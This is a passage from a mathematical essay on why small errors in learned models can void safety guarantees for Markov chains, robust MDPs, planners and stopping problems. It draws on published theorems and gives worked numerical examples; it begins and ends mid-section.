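Over a fixed number of steps T, the failure probability is at most Tδ, where δ is the TV error per step, so the guarantee is continuous in δ, with slope T. Without a time limit, the failure probability is 0 if δ is zero and 1 if δ is positive, however small, so the guarantee is discontinuous at zero.

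At each step, TV is 0.0001, and so is W1 if the two states are one unit apart. Reverse KL is −ln(1 − δ), which is also about 0.0001. The true probability of failure is exactly 1 − e^(−total), where the total is the reverse KL summed over all steps. Forward KL and the largest ratio P/Q are infinite because the model gives zero probability to a failure that can really happen. Those infinite values are the right warning, but designers cannot calculate them without knowing P. They can only measure the model's loss on recorded data, which stays perfect until the first failure is recorded. A record of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no failure.

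*On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves that the probability of ever reaching a target state is lower semicontinuous in the transition probabilities. If the target is a failure state, the probability of failure can therefore jump up but not down when reality differs slightly from the model, and upward jumps are the ones a safety guarantee needs to rule out. The portmanteau theorem gives the same result if we treat two trajectories as close when they agree for a long time. "Ever fails" is then an open event, because any trajectory that agrees with a failing one for long enough also fails. The trajectory that never fails is on the event's boundary, since it is the limit of trajectories that fail later and later. Q puts all its probability on that trajectory, just as the vehicle's model put all its probability on the line.

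### When the same transitions are possible

The jump cannot happen if the model and reality allow exactly the same transitions. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves this for finite Markov chains and for games in which two players choose moves that affect the next state. The proof covers any parity objective, which assigns a number to each state and requires that the smallest number occurring infinitely often be even. Such objectives include "never fail" and "keep returning to base". The value of a game is the highest probability the first player can guarantee of meeting the objective. In a Markov chain nobody has a choice, so the value is the probability that the chain meets the objective.

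The theorem uses a ratio distance between transition kernels. It is the largest factor by which any transition probability differs between the two systems, in either direction, minus 1. If one system gives a transition probability 0.010, the other gives it 0.011, and no other pair differs by a larger factor, the distance is 0.1. If only one of them allows some transition, the distance is infinite. For two systems with the same possible transitions, ratio distance r and |S| states, Chatterjee proves that

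|value under P − value under Q| ≤ (1 + r)^(2|S|) − 1.

The right side goes to zero as r does, so the value is continuous. With 10 states and r = 0.001, the value can change by at most 0.02.

Chatterjee uses a two-state example to show that the condition on transitions is needed. At first, the system stays forever in whichever state it starts in. The example then changes the first state so that the system moves from it to the second with probability ε. The objective is to visit the second state infinitely often. Starting from the first state, the value is 0 before the change and 1 after it, for every ε > 0. This is the safe-and-failed chain again, with failure as the objective.

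The proof for Markov chains first adds discounting by making the system stop at each step with some small probability. A formula due to Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell gives the probability of stopping in any particular state as a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, both with nonnegative coefficients and degree at most |S|. If every transition probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + r, each product of up to |S| of them changes by a factor of at most (1 + r)^|S|. Because the coefficients are nonnegative, no terms cancel, so the same bound applies to each polynomial, and their ratio changes by a factor of at most (1 + r)^(2|S|). This bound does not depend on the probability of stopping, so it still holds as that probability goes to zero. Earlier bounds became trivial in this limit because they depended on the stopping probability.

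For Markov chains, the proof therefore gives a stronger result than the theorem: the value changes by at most a factor of (1 + r)^(2|S|). This is much more useful for rare dangers. With 100 states and r = 0.01, the factor is 7.3, so a failure probability of one in a million can rise to at most 7.3 in a million. The bound on the difference is above 1 in this case, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

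### Relative and absolute errors

Suppose the safe system can also finish its task. At each step it fails with probability p, finishes safely with probability q, and otherwise continues. Over unlimited time it must either fail or finish, and it fails with probability p/(p + q). This depends only on the ratio of p to q, and not on the probability of continuing, because there is no limit on the number of steps.

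With p = 10⁻⁸ and q = 10⁻⁶, the failure probability is about 1%. If p and q are each wrong by a factor of at most 1.1, the true failure probability is at most 1.2%. If p is too low by 0.0001, the true failure probability is 99%. The TV error is again only 0.0001, but that is ten thousand times the original p. *A Proof of the Vieille Result Using a Kind of Discount Factor* (2011) makes the same distinction between relative and absolute changes for Markov chains in general, and attributes the discontinuity under absolute changes to the unlimited number of stages.

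An absolute error is harmless only if it is small compared with the smallest positive transition probability η. If no probability is wrong by more than d < η and the possible transitions are the same, the ratio distance is at most d/(η − d). Chatterjee's main text gives d/η, which is too small when the error lowers a probability, but an example in the appendix uses the correct form. With d = 0.0001, the ratio distance is at most about 0.01 if η = 0.01, but could be as large as 1 if η = 0.0002.

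With more states, the guarantee allows a larger change in outcome for the same change in step probabilities, and this is not just an artefact of the proof. Chatterjee considers a random walk on a line with an absorbing state at each end. A fair walk that starts in the middle ends at the left with probability 0.50. With 101 states, increasing the probability of stepping left from 0.500 to 0.501 raises this to 0.55. The theorem allows a change of 0.50, ten times the actual change, but the actual change also grows in proportion to the number of states while the error in the step probability is small.

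The same argument applies to a plan made with a slightly wrong model. For a system with one decision-maker, Chatterjee shows how accurate the model's probabilities must be for a simple optimal plan to remain nearly optimal in reality. With 10 states and η = 0.01, an absolute error of up to 2.5 in a million lowers the probability of success by at most 0.02. This guarantee again requires the model to include every transition that can occur in reality.

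### Robust models that keep the structure

Researchers build the condition into robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions over the next state and the planner assumes the worst one. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) calls its version the Constant-Support Assumption, which requires all distributions in the same set to allow the same next states.

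Without such a condition, a worst case may not exist. In their example, an adversary picks a number p, and at each step the system moves to a goal with probability p and to a sink with probability p². It ends at the goal with probability 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks but is 0 when p = 0. An adversary who wants the system to reach the goal can always do slightly better with a smaller positive p. Under constant support, the value is continuous in the adversary's choices, so a worst choice exists if the sets of allowed choices are closed. Meggendorfer and colleagues use this to calculate values with guaranteed precision, and their program solves models with a million states in under a minute.

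Another approach limits the size of the set. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study long-run average reward and point out that an ordinary uncertainty set can contain systems whose long-run behaviour depends on where they start. The standard equations then fail, so they require a small radius. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give an explicit limit for sets that contain every distribution within a given KL divergence of the model's. If p_min is the model's smallest positive transition probability, the radius must be below

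ln(1/(1 − p_min)).

This is exactly the KL divergence that results from deleting an outcome of probability p_min and rescaling the rest. A smaller set therefore contains no distribution that removes an outcome from the model, and no KL set of this kind contains a distribution that adds one.

These conditions make the calculation well behaved, but the model can still be wrong. In the safe-and-failed chain, as with the vehicle, a KL set around the model contains only the model itself, so the robust calculation gives a failure probability of 0 when the true probability is 1. The real system is outside the set, so the continuity that constant support guarantees within the set doesn't extend to it.

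A TV set does include the missing failure. Lu and colleagues prove that for TV and Wasserstein sets, the robust average-reward equation has a solution for any positive radius. If the safe state earns 1 per step and the failed state 0, the worst long-run average over a TV set is 0 for every positive radius, while the model's own average is 1. The robust calculation accounts for the failure, but its result is the same for a radius of 0.1 and a radius of 10⁻¹². The difference appears only in the bias span, which in this chain is the extra total reward from starting in the safe state rather than the failed one. The span is 1/radius, or 10,000 for a radius of 0.0001, because the system survives that many steps on average.

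### Whether data can show that a transition is impossible

Chatterjee argues that the condition is often realistic because engineers usually know which variables can change in each state of a system and only have to estimate how often they do. Meggendorfer and colleagues make a similar argument, and add that enough samples can reveal the possible transitions. The argument is convincing for a communication protocol whose code lists every possible next state, but much less so for a robot in a public street, where the transitions that matter most may be ones nobody thought of.

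A finite sample alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. If a transition has probability p, then n independent observations all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After n observations without a failure, any failure rate up to about 3/n therefore remains plausible at 95% confidence. For 10,000 observations, this limit is 0.0003 per step, three times the true rate in the example. The limit shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

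Over a run of T steps, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(T/n). If the run is as long as the test, the limit is 0.95, which is almost no guarantee. Lowering the limit to 1% requires a test about 300 times as long as the run, and lowering it to one in a million requires a test about three million times as long. These figures assume that the failure rate stays the same after deployment, and they cover only one transition. To cover 1,000 combinations of state and action at once, with n observations of each, designers must replace 3/n with about 9.9/n.

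Designers need an added assumption to conclude from data without failures that failure is impossible. Meggendorfer and colleagues mention one that is weaker than constant support, namely that the designers know a minimum for the positive transition probabilities. If they know that every possible transition has probability at least 0.0001, then 30,000 observations without a failure rule out a transition to failure at 95% confidence. But the minimum has to come from knowledge of the system, since the data fit a smaller value equally well.

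Designers can at least find out which of their conclusions depend on missing transitions. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies a distance from 0 to 1 between the behaviour of two states in a Markov chain. Engineers use it to decide whether they can analyse one state in place of another. The distance is the probability that two runs of the chain, one from each state, ever show different labels when their random moves are coordinated to make this as unlikely as possible. In one of the paper's examples, state s is at distance 0.05 from both t and u. A slight change in the transition probabilities changes the distance to t only slightly, but makes the distance to u jump to 1.

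For two states at distance zero, Fatmi and colleagues prove that the distance is continuous exactly when the two runs can be coordinated so that they meet in the same state with probability 1. Once they have met, they can stay together whatever the transition probabilities are. The paper extends this result to all pairs of states and gives a polynomial-time test for continuity, which adds little computation to calculating the distance. Before merging states in a model estimated from data, a designer could run the test to see where a small error could matter, though it doesn't show whether the error exists.

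### Ways to restore a guarantee

The simplest remedy is to limit the guarantee to a fixed number of steps. The bound of Tδ then holds whatever transitions the model lacks, but to keep the added failure probability below one in a million over 100,000 steps, the TV error per step must be below 10⁻¹¹. Risk still accumulates if the guarantee is renewed at the end of each period. A 1% risk in each period adds up to a risk of about 63% over a hundred periods.

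Discounting also restores continuity. If a failure at step t counts for γᵗ of its full weight, the expected weight of failure in the two-state chain is γδ/(1 − γ + γδ), which goes to zero with δ for every γ below 1. With δ = 0.0001, it is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and 0.50 for γ = 0.9999. Even when the discounted figure is 0.01, the system will almost certainly fail within 100,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 1,000 counts for only 0.00004 of its full weight, so an agent with this objective would accept that catastrophe in exchange for a trivial gain today.

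Lu and colleagues avoid that drawback by using discounting only as a step in the calculation. They set γ = 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of samples for each state-action pair, so the discounting weakens as data accumulate and the result approaches the long-run average. Their theorem gives a sufficient number of samples, which grows with the square of the bias span. For a TV set of radius 0.0001 around the two-state chain, about 10¹³ samples per pair are sufficient to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, though far fewer may be enough.

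A third remedy is to give every outcome a minimum probability, or floor, in the model. No transition is then missing, and forward KL and the largest ratio P/Q are finite. A floor of 3/n is also at least as high as the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of an outcome never seen in n observations. In the two-state chain, however, any positive floor makes eventual failure certain. The false proof of safety no longer holds, but there is no valid proof to replace it, and a well-built system can't be distinguished from a bad one over unlimited time. They can be distinguished over a limited time, where a floor of 0.0001, for example, gives a failure probability of 9.5% over 1,000 steps.

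Floors also use up probability when there are many outcomes. With 50,000 possible next tokens, a floor of one in a million for each takes up 5% of the total. Designers can set floors for what the world might do, but should not set them for the agent's actions, because an optimiser could amplify those small probabilities. They also can't set a floor for an outcome that is not on their list, unless they add a state for "anything else" and count it as a failure.

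If failures are repairable, designers can change the system itself so that it recovers. Suppose the failed system returns to the safe state with probability 0.01 at each step, both in the model and in reality. The long-run share of time in the failed state is then δ/(δ + 0.01), which is 0 in the model and about 1% in reality. This guarantee is continuous with a steepness of at most 100, even though the model still lacks the failure transition.

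Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general version of this idea. They assume that from any starting state and under any sequence of simple policies, L steps of the model have at least some probability β of landing in a common distribution. Rare resets are enough to ensure this. A TV error of up to ρ per step lowers the overlap between runs from different starting states by at most 2Lρ, so some overlap remains if ρ is below β/(2L). For a reset probability of 0.01 at every step, that limit is 0.005, and a second condition in the paper can lower it further. Resets protect long-run averages but don't help against an irreparable failure, because the probability of failing at least once is still 1.

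## Guarantees for agents that observe and act in steps

When an agent plans with a learned model, its actions determine which of the model's errors it encounters. An error bound that is good enough for a system that runs without an agent's input may therefore be too weak for a planner. The model here is a transition kernel, which gives the distribution of the next state for each state and action. The plan is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed.

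Kara and Yüksel consider a planner whose model Q converges to the true system P. They ask whether the lowest cost achievable in the model approaches the lowest cost achievable in reality, and whether the real cost of the policy that is optimal in the model also approaches that real minimum. Either can be true without the other, but if both are, the policy's real cost approaches the cost predicted by the model, as a safety guarantee requires.

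### A good plan with a wrong prediction

In one of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the state is a number between −1 and 1. At each step, the agent guesses the state, and its loss is the square of its error. The guesses don't affect the state, and the observations are pure noise, but the agent knows that the state starts at 1. In the true system, the state jumps from 1 or −1 to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and moves from anywhere else to 0. The model is the same except that the jumps from 1 or −1 end at 1 − 1/n or −(1 − 1/n). The largest W1 error over all states and actions is therefore only 1/n.

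After the start, the best guess is 0 in both the model and reality. In reality, the agent then incurs a loss of 1 at every step, which adds up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In the model, the first jump lands just inside ±1, and the system then moves to 0 and stays there. The agent incurs a loss only once, and the total approaches 0.9 as n grows. The planned policy is the best possible one, but its loss in reality is ten times its loss in the model.

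The discontinuity in the vehicle example came from a sharp line between safe and unsafe. Here the cost function is continuous, and the discontinuity comes from the true kernel, which sends the system to very different states from 1 and from 0.999. A tiny error in one step moves the model to a state where the next step is completely different.

### A bad plan with a correct prediction

In another of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the true system moves to state 1 from every state. Of the agent's three actions, 0 and 1 carry a penalty equal to the amount, if any, by which the state exceeds 1, while action 2 always carries a penalty of 3. In the model, an agent that starts at 0 and keeps choosing action 1 moves to 1 − 1/n, stays there and incurs no penalty.

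This agent never enters the gap between 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n, so its plan is optimal from that start whatever it prescribes inside the gap. Suppose it prescribes action 2 there. The real system sits at 1, in the middle of the gap, and the agent pays 3 at every step after the first. With γ = 0.9 that comes to 27, although the lowest achievable cost is 0 in both the model and reality. (The paper's formula gives 30 because it also charges for the first step.)

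The remedy is to require a plan that is optimal from every starting state, including states that are unreachable under the model. Dynamic programming produces such a plan because it works out the best action for every state. Training a policy on simulated runs from a single start does not, because the training does not determine what the policy does in states that the simulator never visits.

### A bound in total variation

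Both answers are yes if the model's error is small in TV for every state and action at once. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and M, and that P and Q give next-state distributions with a TV of at most δ, whatever the state and action. Run the same policy in both systems. Each step adds at most δ to the probability that the two runs have separated, so the expected costs at step k differ by at most Mkδ. Summing over all steps with discount factor γ gives

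|cost under P − cost under Q| ≤ Mδ × γ/(1 − γ)².

If the right side is e, every policy's cost changes by at most e, and so does the lowest cost. The planned policy's real cost is at most e above its cost in the model. In the model, it costs no more than the truly best policy, whose cost there is at most e above its real cost. The planned policy's real cost is therefore at most 2e above the best policy's.

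Kara and Yüksel prove these bounds for costs that can be positive or negative, measuring TV on a scale from 0 to 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, their bounds are 2e for the prediction and 4e for the plan. Both halve when costs are never negative. The bounds hold whether the agent sees the whole state, part of it or none of it.

The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99. With M = 1 and δ = 0.001, the error in the predicted cost is at most 0.09 out of a possible total of 10 for γ = 0.9, and at most 9.9 out of a possible 100 for γ = 0.99. The safe-and-failed chain from the previous section comes close to the bound. If the failed state has a cost of 1 per step and the model omits a failure probability of 0.001, the prediction is wrong by 0.089 for γ = 0.9.

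### Why the error must be small for all actions at once

It isn't enough for the TV error to go to zero for each action separately. Kara and Yüksel show this with an action u that can be any number from 0 to 1. In the nth model, the next state is uniform between uⁿ and 1 + uⁿ. In reality, it is uniform between 0 and 1 if u is below 1, and between 1 and 2 if u is 1. The TV error is zero at u = 1 and uⁿ at any fixed u below 1, so it goes to zero for every action as n grows.

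States between about 0.37 and 1.37 have cost 1, apart from short ramps at the two ends, and all other states have cost 2. The planner therefore picks the action for which uⁿ is 0.37, with a predicted average cost of 1.1 per step. That action actually leads to the interval from 0 to 1, where the average cost is 1.42. As the model improves, the planner moves to an action closer to 1, and the TV error at the chosen action stays at 0.37.

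In this example the prediction fails, but the planned action is still the best one, because all actions below 1 have the same effect in reality and u = 1 is worse. Kara and Yüksel also list it as a failure of the plan. The plan would fail if there were another action that moved the system, both in the model and in reality, to a state with cost 1.2. The planner would reject that action because the model predicts a cost of 1.1 for the original one, whose actual cost is 1.42.

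The planner searches for the model's most favourable errors, as the quantilizer did with its learned base. With finitely many states and actions, an error that vanishes for each state-action pair also vanishes uniformly across all of them. Kara and Yüksel conclude that for such systems, estimating the kernel by counting observed transitions is enough, provided that training would visit every state-action pair infinitely often if it continued forever. With a continuous range of actions, the TV error must also vanish when the action changes along with the model.

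### When a small W1 error is enough

A model with slightly wrong equations may converge to the true system only weakly, so the TV bound may never apply. Kara and Yüksel prove that weak convergence is enough for both the prediction and the plan under four conditions:

- The next-state distributions in the model and in reality change continuously, in the weak sense, with the state and action.
- The model's next-state distribution still converges to the true one when the state and action shift slightly as the model improves.
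- The cost is continuous, bounded and never negative, and the set of actions is compact.
- The distribution of the agent's observations changes continuously in TV with the state.

The example with jumps between 1 and −1 violates the first two conditions. The fourth condition holds if the agent sees the state plus noise that has a density, because nearby states then look nearly the same and no policy can treat them very differently on average. An agent that sees the state exactly does not meet this condition. The prediction still converges, but the plan is sure to converge only if it is optimal from every starting state. More precise observation therefore makes it harder to carry a guarantee over from the model, because a policy can then react to differences smaller than the model's error.

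Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, bound the loss in terms of the largest W1 error over all states and actions. A short derivation shows where such a bound comes from. Suppose that the cost changes by at most K per unit of distance, and that moving the current state by one unit moves the next-state distribution by at most α in W1. If γα is below 1, the lowest achievable cost changes by at most

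L = K/(1 − γα)

per unit of distance between starting states. A W1 error of w at one step then changes the future cost by at most γLw, and the discounted sum over all steps is γLw/(1 − γ). With K = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 90w. In the example with jumps, α is infinite, so the derivation gives no bound.

The factor of 90 cannot be lowered here. Suppose the real system stays at 0, the model drifts by w at each step, and the cost is the distance from 0. The model's discounted cost is exactly 90w. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel, 2020) uses the same drift with a cost capped at 1. The model's long-run average cost is then 1 for every positive w, which shows that these conditions are not enough without discounting.

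Noise in the system helps, as it did for the vehicle. *Robustness of Stochastic Optimal Control for Controlled Regime-Switching Diffusions with Incorrect Models* (Pradhan and Rathia, 2025) studies systems that move continuously but occasionally switch to a different regime. If noise acts in every direction, both the prediction and the plan converge when the model's equations converge to the true ones at almost every point. A policy within ε of optimal in a good enough model is then within 3ε of optimal in the real system.

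These results assume that the agent knows how its observations depend on the state. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) drops this assumption. It treats the agent's belief, meaning its distribution over the current state given everything it has seen, as the state of a new system, and bounds the error in that system's kernel. To bound the error in cost, it multiplies this kernel bound by how steeply the optimal cost changes with the belief. Both quantities must use the same distance between beliefs.

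### What the agent knows when it decides

We can measure the error of a model that generates whole histories by the W1 distance between its distribution over histories and the true one, but this distance ignores when information arrives. Suppose the first step of the true process P is always 0 and the second is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model Q generates either ε followed by +1 or −ε followed by −1, also with equal probability. If we pair the histories that have the same second step, they differ only by ε at the first step, so the W1 distance between P and Q is ε.

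Suppose an agent watches the first step and then either stops and receives 0, or continues and receives the value of the second step. Under P the agent learns nothing from the first step, so its best expected payoff is 0. Under Q it continues after ε and stops after −ε, which earns ½ on average. *The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* (2025) uses this pair to show that the values of stopping problems need not converge when the distributions converge in W1.

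The safety risk is that the model contains a warning sign that doesn't exist in reality. The policy "stop if the first step is negative" never incurs a loss under Q, but it incurs a loss half the time under P, however small ε is.

The pairing that makes W1 small uses information from the future. After one step, the two histories of P are identical, so it is not yet possible to tell which to pair with ε and which with −ε. *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) describes this use of the future as almost cheating.

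The adapted Wasserstein distance between two processes is the smallest average distance between paired histories, summed over the steps, when the pairing cannot use future information. This means that, given each process's history up to any step, its future must be independent of the other process's history up to that step.

The first steps of P and Q differ by ε under any pairing. If Q's first step is ε, its second step will be +1, but P's is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, because the pairing cannot use P's second step before it happens. The second steps then differ by 0 half the time and by 2 the other half, an average of 1. The same holds if Q's first step is −ε, so the adapted distance is 1 + ε. Blanchet, Larsson and colleagues (2024) call this pair the standard example in *Bounding adapted Wasserstein metrics* and give the same value.

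A small adapted distance protects an agent that decides when to stop. Given a pairing that doesn't look ahead, an agent that faces P can imitate any stopping rule designed for Q. At each step it draws a simulated step of Q from the pairing, using only what has happened so far, and stops when the rule would stop the simulated process. If payoffs change by at most L per unit of distance, the imitation loses at most L times the adapted distance on average. *The Wasserstein space of stochastic processes* (2021) proves that the adapted distance also limits how much the value of optimal stopping can differ between P and Q.

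*All Adapted Topologies Are Equal* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for processes with a fixed number of steps, the adapted distance gives the coarsest topology that makes optimal stopping continuous. In other words, if the value of every stopping problem with continuous, bounded payoffs is continuous under some notion of closeness, then closeness in that sense implies closeness in the adapted sense (with a bounded distance between states). The paper also shows that several notions that economists and probabilists had proposed independently give the same topology. One of them, due to the economist Martin Hellwig, compares the joint distribution of the history so far and the forecast of the future. In the example, the forecast after one step is an even chance under P but a certainty under Q.

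The earlier TV bound for expected values implies that TV between whole histories also limits how much expected payoffs can differ in any decision problem with bounded payoffs. But TV is 1 in the example, so it gives no useful bound there, even when the agent never acts on the first step.

Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues use a variant of the adapted distance to bound a trader's expected shortfall when the price model is wrong. The trader has promised a payoff that changes by at most L per unit of change in the price path, and may hold at most k units of the asset. If some strategy always covers the payoff under the model, then some strategy, possibly a different one, has an expected shortfall in reality of at most 6(k + L) times the distance between the model and reality. If the trader keeps the original strategy, the bound has an extra term that grows with how sharply the strategy reacts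 to prices.

### False foresight in models built from samples

Raw data can produce the same failure without any recording error. *Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance* (2020) uses a random walk with two standard normal steps to show that the value of a stopping problem, calculated from raw samples, need not converge to the true value. Suppose the agent's loss is its position when it stops. Every stopping rule has a true average loss of 0, because the second step has mean 0 whatever the first step was. But if the model is a list of recorded walks, no two walks share the same first position, so the first position determines the second. The planner can then stop at the lower of the two positions in every walk. Its predicted average loss approaches −0.40 as the number of samples grows, while the true value stays at 0.

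Grouping similar first positions removes this false foresight if each group contains many samples. The planner then has to act on the average of what followed, which is close to what an agent in the real system would know.

If forecasts change gradually with the history, a small ordinary W1 distance ensures a small adapted distance. Blanchet and colleagues prove that the adapted distance is then at most a constant times √W1, where the constant depends on how steeply the forecasts can change. In the example with the false warning, the forecast changes from certain loss to certain gain over a distance of 2ε, so the steepness goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

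They also show that if noise of a fixed size blurs both processes, the adapted distance between the blurred processes goes to zero exactly when ordinary W1 does. With ε = 0.001 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the first step, the agent can hardly tell which case it is in, so the value of being able to stop falls from 0.5 to 0.004, close to its true value of 0.

The direction of the error also matters. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Continuity Properties of Value Functions in Information Structures*, recall that for a single agent, under mild conditions, the lowest achievable cost is upper semicontinuous under weak convergence. The limit can lose information but cannot gain it. A model without a warning sign therefore gives a cautious estimate of the cost when the real warning is faint, at least if the agent can adjust its policy, but models with fainter and fainter warnings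 can underestimate the cost when there is no real warning.

The paper's main results are about several agents that each have only part of the information. The value stays continuous under TV if the agents share a goal or if two agents have exactly opposed goals, but in other games it can jump even under TV. For example, suppose a second agent turns left if it thinks rain is more likely than not and right otherwise, and a right turn harms the first agent. Lowering the probability of rain from 0.5001 to 0.4999 is a TV change of 0.0002, but it takes the harm from impossible to certain.

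### Predictions about rare actions

A planner also asks a model what will happen after a particular action, which is a question about a conditional probability. Let A be the event that the action occurs and B the outcome of interest. If A has positive probability under both distributions, then

|P(B given A) − Q(B given A)| ≤ TV(P, Q)/P(A).

To prove this, write q for Q(B given A). Then P(A) × (P(B given A) − q) equals

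(1 − q) × (P(A and B) − Q(A and B)) + q × (Q(A without B) − P(A without B)).

Both differences are at most TV in size, and their weights, 1 − q and q, sum to one. (Bounding the errors in P(A and B) and in P(A) separately gives the looser bound 2·TV/P(A).)

Suppose an action occurs in one of every 10,000 histories and always leads to disaster. A model that predicts the action is harmless, and is right about everything else, has a joint TV error of 0.0001. The error is the same if the action is always harmless and the model predicts disaster. In both cases the bound is 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, so the joint error guarantees nothing about the model's predictions after this action. An agent that plans with the first model might take the disastrous action at every opportunity. The designers would need a joint TV error of at most one in a million to guarantee that the predicted probability of disaster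 after this action is within one percentage point of the true value.

If the model gets the frequency of each action right, the joint TV error is the average of the errors after each action, weighted by those frequencies. A planner may choose actions at different frequencies from those in the data, so Kara and Yüksel's bound uses the largest error over all actions instead of an average.

Forward KL has the same weakness. A joint KL of 0.0001 nats allows a KL of 1 nat after an action that occurs once in 10,000 histories. A two-sided bound on likelihood ratios is much stronger. If P and Q agree on the probability of every event to within a factor of 1 + η, their conditional probabilities agree to within a factor of (1 + η)², because each is a ratio of two event probabilities. With η = 0.1, that factor is 1.21, however rare the action is.

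Bayesian updating raises the same problem, because a posterior is a distribution conditioned on the data. The probability of the data under the prior takes the place of P(A), and it usually shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose one prior puts all its weight on the hypothesis that a coin is fair. Another puts a weight of one in a million on the hypothesis that the next 20 tosses will follow one particular sequence, and the rest on a fair coin. The TV distance between the priors is one in a million. A fair coin produces that sequence with probability 2⁻²⁰, which is also about one in a million. If the sequence occurs, the hypothesis that predicted it has a posterior weight of 0.51 under the second prior and 0 under the first.

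Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan showed that, for some classes of priors, arbitrarily small changes in TV or the Prokhorov distance can move a posterior estimate almost anywhere in its range. Björn Sprungk proved that, for fixed data and a bounded likelihood, the posterior does depend continuously on the prior in several distances, including W1, but becomes more sensitive as the data become more informative. For a learner that updates repeatedly, *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) derives stability bounds in TV, W1 and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. It derives at least one of its W1 bounds from the corresponding TV bound, so that bound requires the approximation to be accurate in TV.

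## Which errors learned models make

Training makes some of these distances small and leaves others large. For a language model Q, which learns to predict the next token of a text, the training loss is the average of −ln Q(x) over texts x from P. It splits into two parts:

loss = KL(P‖Q) + entropy of P.

The entropy is the average of −ln P(x) under P. It does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss by some amount lowers forward KL by the same amount. But nobody can calculate the KL from the loss, because nobody knows the entropy of human text. A loss of 2 nats per token could be all entropy, or it could include 0.1 nats of KL. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can estimate the KL directly when a model learns from another model instead of from people, because the teacher's probabilities are available.

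A small KL per token does not guarantee a small TV error over a whole text. KL adds up over tokens, so 0.1 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality limits the TV error to 0.22 for a single token, but its limit for the whole text is 7, which is useless because TV never exceeds 1.

### What samples can establish

A list of recorded stops stays at a TV of 1 from the smooth distribution that produced it, and a more sophisticated estimation method does not always help. Devroye and Györfi present their 1990 theorem in *Distribution and Density Estimation* (2002). It shows that for every method there is some distribution from which its estimates always stay more than ¼ away in TV, however many samples it receives.

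The proof uses random numbers written as endless strings of zeros and ones. Each distribution in the family fixes some of the digits at 0 and chooses each of the others by a fair coin toss. The event "digit k is 0" therefore has probability 1 or ½, and we could tell which digits are fixed from an estimate that is within ¼ of the truth on every such event. But a digit chosen by coin toss has probability 2⁻ⁿ of being 0 in all n samples. For 20 samples that is about one in a million, and since there are infinitely many digits, the method is certain to misjudge some of them.

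The distributions on which an estimator fails in this way are unusual. Devroye and Györfi show that a histogram converges in TV to any distribution with a density, provided that the cells shrink and their number grows more slowly than the number of samples. KL is harder to control. Even when the outcomes are positive integers, every estimator has some distribution of finite entropy for which forward KL is infinite with probability 1.

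With finitely many outcomes, raw frequencies approach the true distribution in TV at a rate that depends on the number of outcomes. After n samples, the typical error in the frequency of an outcome with probability p is at most √(p/n), so the average TV error is at most half the sum of these terms. For 50,000 equally likely tokens and a million samples, this bound is 0.11. With infinitely many outcomes, the sum can be infinite. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, note that no bound can then hold for all distributions, and give bounds that depend on the sample itself, through the sum of the square roots of the observed frequencies.

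Raw samples do better in W1. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that, if the tails are thin enough, the average W1 error of N samples shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2) in one dimension and N^(−1/d) in d dimensions for d ≥ 3. (In two dimensions there is an extra logarithm.) These rates are the best possible in general. For d ≥ 3, this is because if a cube is divided into N small cubes, N random samples leave about 37% of them empty. The probability that belongs in the empty cubes has to travel a distance comparable to the side of a small cube, which is N^(−1/d) times the side of the large one.

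Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data in one dimension, about 1,000 times as much in ten dimensions and about 10³⁰ times as much in a hundred. Heavy tails also slow convergence, because a sample misses the most extreme values. For the earlier harm distribution with tail t^(−1.5), the W1 error shrinks no faster than N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data even in one dimension. But for a distribution concentrated on a few points, the error shrinks at the rate N^(−1/2) in any dimension.

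For an agent that acts in steps, the relevant distance is the adapted one. If the estimator groups similar histories, its error in this distance shrinks as data is added, but slowly. *Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance* proves a rate of N^(−1/(dT)) for N samples of T steps in d ≥ 3 dimensions, if forecasts change gradually with the history. At that rate, with three dimensions and ten steps, halving the error takes about a billion times as much data. The error shrinks much faster if the next state depends only on the current one and the estimator uses this fact. In general, a learned model can beat these rates only by assuming something about P, and its error is then small only if the assumption is right.

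### Probability that the model lacks

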